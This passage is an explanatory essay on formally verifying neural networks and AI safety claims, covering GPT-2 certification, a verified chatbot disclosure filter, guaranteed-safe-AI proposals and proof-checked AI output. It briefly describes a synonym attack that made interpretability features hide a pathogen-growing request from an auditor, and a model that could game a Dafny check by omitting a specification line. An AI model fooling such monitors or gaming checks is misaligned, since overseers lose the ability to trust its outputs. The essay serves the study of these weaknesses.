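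Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report that adjustable bounds for attention let them verify many cases that earlier methods could not. Memory also limits verification, since verifiers usually have to fit a whole calculation on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts the techniques developers use to train a model across many processors.

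According to Ladner and colleagues, the transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Each has three attention heads (a *head* is one copy of the attention calculation). Verifiers must prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the answer. The proposers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They also replaced a standard component called layer normalisation. The networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

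For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Today's leading models are much larger.

### What researchers have proved about GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless tried to verify GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. For some texts, they certified that the smallest version, with 124 million weights, would predict the same next token even if every number in the embeddings changed slightly, by at most 0.001 to 0.002. They put these changes at 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the certified region around each text contains no other text.

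These certificates are also not strict proofs. The method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation and requires a bound on its error. A guaranteed bound exists, but Zhang and colleagues used a tighter estimate from samples and doubled it for safety. With a smaller safety factor, two certified cases turned out to be false. With the factors they chose, attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

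Their results for GPT-2's first layer do not need this estimate and are directly relevant to opacity. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads that find repeated names in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each head would still attend most to the same token after changes of up to 0.0005. They could prove this in all 60 test sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. An engineer who looked only at the original sentences might have given both heads the same label.

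In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the replacement networks that researchers use to explain language models, like the one Lindsey and colleagues trained for circuit tracing. They tested changes that people might actually make to a text, such as replacing words with synonyms. In one example, the most active features for a sentence described growing a pathogen. After a synonym attack, the main features described workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request pass.

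Ladner and Althoff bounded the difference between such a replacement and the model by joining the two into one network that outputs this difference, then applying a verifier to it. For one of GPT-2's early layers, they proved that each number in the replacement's output always differed from the original by less than 1. That is not very close, since swapping in synonyms could change the model's own values by about as much. The proven gap was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so the increase was not just due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining a replacement using the verifier's bounds reduced the proven gap by about 90%.

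These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they ran altered sentences through GPT-2, recorded the values that reached each layer, and drew a region around those values. An altered sentence they had not tried could produce values outside that region.

Ladner and Althoff hope to combine proofs about individual layers into a proof about the whole model. Suppose a verifier has proved that one layer's outputs stay between −0.4 and 0.5 for all permitted inputs. If the desired property of the next layer has been proved for every input between −1 and 1, the two proofs can be combined. If it has been proved only for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the first layer may produce outputs that the second proof doesn't cover. For one layer in the middle of GPT-2, the regions that Ladner and Althoff could handle were still about five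 times too small.

A better verifier might close the gap, but the model must also have the property being verified. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in 21% of cases. It is unclear how many of those changes were mistakes. A picture of a cat should keep the label "cat" when its pixels change slightly, but a different word can be a good reason to continue a sentence differently.

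*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids this difficulty by choosing a behaviour with a clear right answer, closing quotation marks. The proof covers a model of GPT-2's size on a stated set of prompts, with a limited choice of next tokens. However, the researchers built the verified mechanism themselves, so the proof does not describe how the original GPT-2 closes quotation marks. They also report a counterexample outside the stated set of prompts, and a new set would need new certificates.

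### A verified filter

Some text systems have a simpler component that a verifier can handle. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. To make this disclosure reliable, a company could put a small classifier in front of a chatbot that recognises the question and triggers a fixed answer.

The safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio and three colleagues proposed for the verification competition, contains a classifier of this kind. A second one deals with medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers created the properties:

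1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?", and generated variations by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variation into an embedding, which here is a list of 30 numbers for the whole sentence.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all these embeddings.
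4. The verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, so it is smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. The 2026 competition used 1,080 of these properties and allowed 20 seconds for each.

The verifier never analyses Sentence-BERT, by far the larger of the two networks. Suppose Sentence-BERT turned each sentence into just two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" becoming (0.2, 0.5) and "Are you a machine?" becoming (0.4, 0.3). The box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. If "Am I talking to a person?" became (0.6, 0.4), it would fall outside the box and the proof would not cover it, even though it asks the same thing. The proof would also guarantee that the classifier wrongly treats "Do you like robots?" as a request for disclosure if that sentence became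 (0.3, 0.4), which is inside the box.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the *embedding gap*. The proof covers lists of numbers, which an unverified network produces from the sentences people care about. A runtime monitor on an aircraft gets its numbers from a sensor whose accuracy engineers can measure, but nobody has a comparable specification for how Sentence-BERT should convert sentences to numbers. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) narrows the gap by verifying a transformer text classifier itself, for example against synonym swaps and changes to gendered terms.

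Even a perfect filter would guarantee nothing about how the chatbot answers the questions that pass through it, so the chatbot could still claim to be human later in the conversation.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think the property to prove should concern what an AI system does to the world rather than its individual outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI system come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

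Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu had all three components: equations of flight, a ban on collisions and a backwards search. Its world model assumed the intruder flies straight ahead, which a real pilot may not do.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the model of the world to include every effect that matters for the specification, but they do not require it to be complete. Where feasible, they want it to err on the side of caution. For example, with ACAS Xu, an engineer could allow the intruder to turn at any rate up to 3 degrees per second. The verifier would then have to rule out many more flight paths, but a successful proof would hold for every pilot who stayed within that limit.

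A year earlier, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger case in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can). Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that selling AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is for drugs.

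### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to check the onboard software, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. For a mission with a 50% chance of failing, perfect software would therefore reduce that chance only to about 40%.

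Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need an accurate description of the body at the start, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

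Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify the harm. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or a private email, so a developer would not know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context, and it is unclear whether a specification against misinformation should forbid it.

One reader replied that Dickson had replaced the proposals with a much more ambitious one. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. A program that compares each order with a list is ordinary software, and engineers can prove that it never approves a sequence on the list. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the list does not include a virus that an AI has just designed, and deciding whether that virus is dangerous again requires modelling the body. The speaker in *Formal Verification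 is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that a proof about biological harm in general would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which properties to prove. The narrow properties are realistic to prove and worth having, but a system that meets them can still do a great deal of damage. Nobody knows how to write down the broad properties that would rule out this damage, or how to build the world model they require.

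Dickson also argues that proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that, if they were practical, we should already be able to name several. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expects that within a decade people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems will be much better at mathematics. Better AI could make proofs common if they have been rare because they took experts too long, but faster proofs won't help much if the reason is that nobody has an accurate enough model.

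### Checking the answer instead of the model

AI systems can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. This makes another approach more attractive, in which the language model must supply a proof with each answer, a conventional program checks the proof, and nobody verifies the model itself.

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write the turn limiter in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model might produce this:

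```
method Limit(r: real) returns (y: real)
  ensures -3.0 <= y <= 3.0
  ensures -3.0 <= r <= 3.0 ==> y == r
{
  if r > 3.0 { y := 3.0; }
  else if r < -3.0 { y := -3.0; }
  else { y := r; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the limit property and the pass-through property. Dafny tries to prove both for every possible r and rejects the program if it can't prove them.

The language model's opacity does not matter for these two properties, because the engineer does not need to know how it came up with the program. Its record on earlier tasks does not matter either, because Dafny checks this particular program. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten would waste time, but Dafny would reject its wrong programs. A network that detects runways can't be checked this way, because nobody can write an "ensures" line that specifies what a runway looks like in a picture.

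Tegmark describes a way to apply the idea to an existing network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to work out the algorithm it had learned, and rewrote that algorithm as a short Python program. They then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

The proof is about the program, so engineers must use the program instead of the network, as Rudin argued they could with any exact explanation. Tegmark calls the case a toy example. Addition has a short exact algorithm, but most of what a language model does may not.

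Ladner and Althoff's own work shows how AI can supply proofs that people don't have to take on trust. They used AI tools to help write the mathematical proofs in their paper in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Lean would have rejected any proof in which the AI had made a mistake. People still had to check that the statements Lean verified were the ones they meant to prove.

Getting the specification right matters more as proofs become easier to produce. If the language model also writes the "ensures" lines, it might leave out the second one, and Dafny would accept a program that always returns 0. An engineer can spot that omission in a two-line specification, but it would be much easier to miss in an operating system's specification, which might run to thousands of lines. The program could also misbehave in ways the specification does not cover, such as running far too slowly.

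AI can also help with proofs about networks, as it did by writing most of Vibecheck. But no prover can show that a model has a property it lacks, and language models probably lack many of the properties people want them to have. When a model does have a property, there may still be no short proof of it, as Gross and colleagues suspected even of very small transformers.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this does not replace work on the safety of AI itself. One reason is that a company that limited its AI to answers with proofs would be competing with companies whose AI could do everything else too. Much of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice or a summary of a meeting, has no formal definition of a correct answer, so a checker cannot verify the answers and users still have to rely on the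 model.
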